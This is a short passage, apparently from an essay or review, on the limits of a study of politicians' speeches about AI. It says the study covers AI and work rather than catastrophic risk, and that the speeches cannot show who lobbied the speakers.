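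The study is limited here mainly because it covers AI and work, not catastrophic risk. Even the speeches that favoured regulation were most often about copyright and the creative industries. A politician who wants to protect musicians from AI might not care about testing frontier models, and one who promotes AI at work might support such tests. The speeches also don't reveal who lobbied the speakers, so they can't show whether investors and researchers have formed the same alliances in other countries as in the United States.
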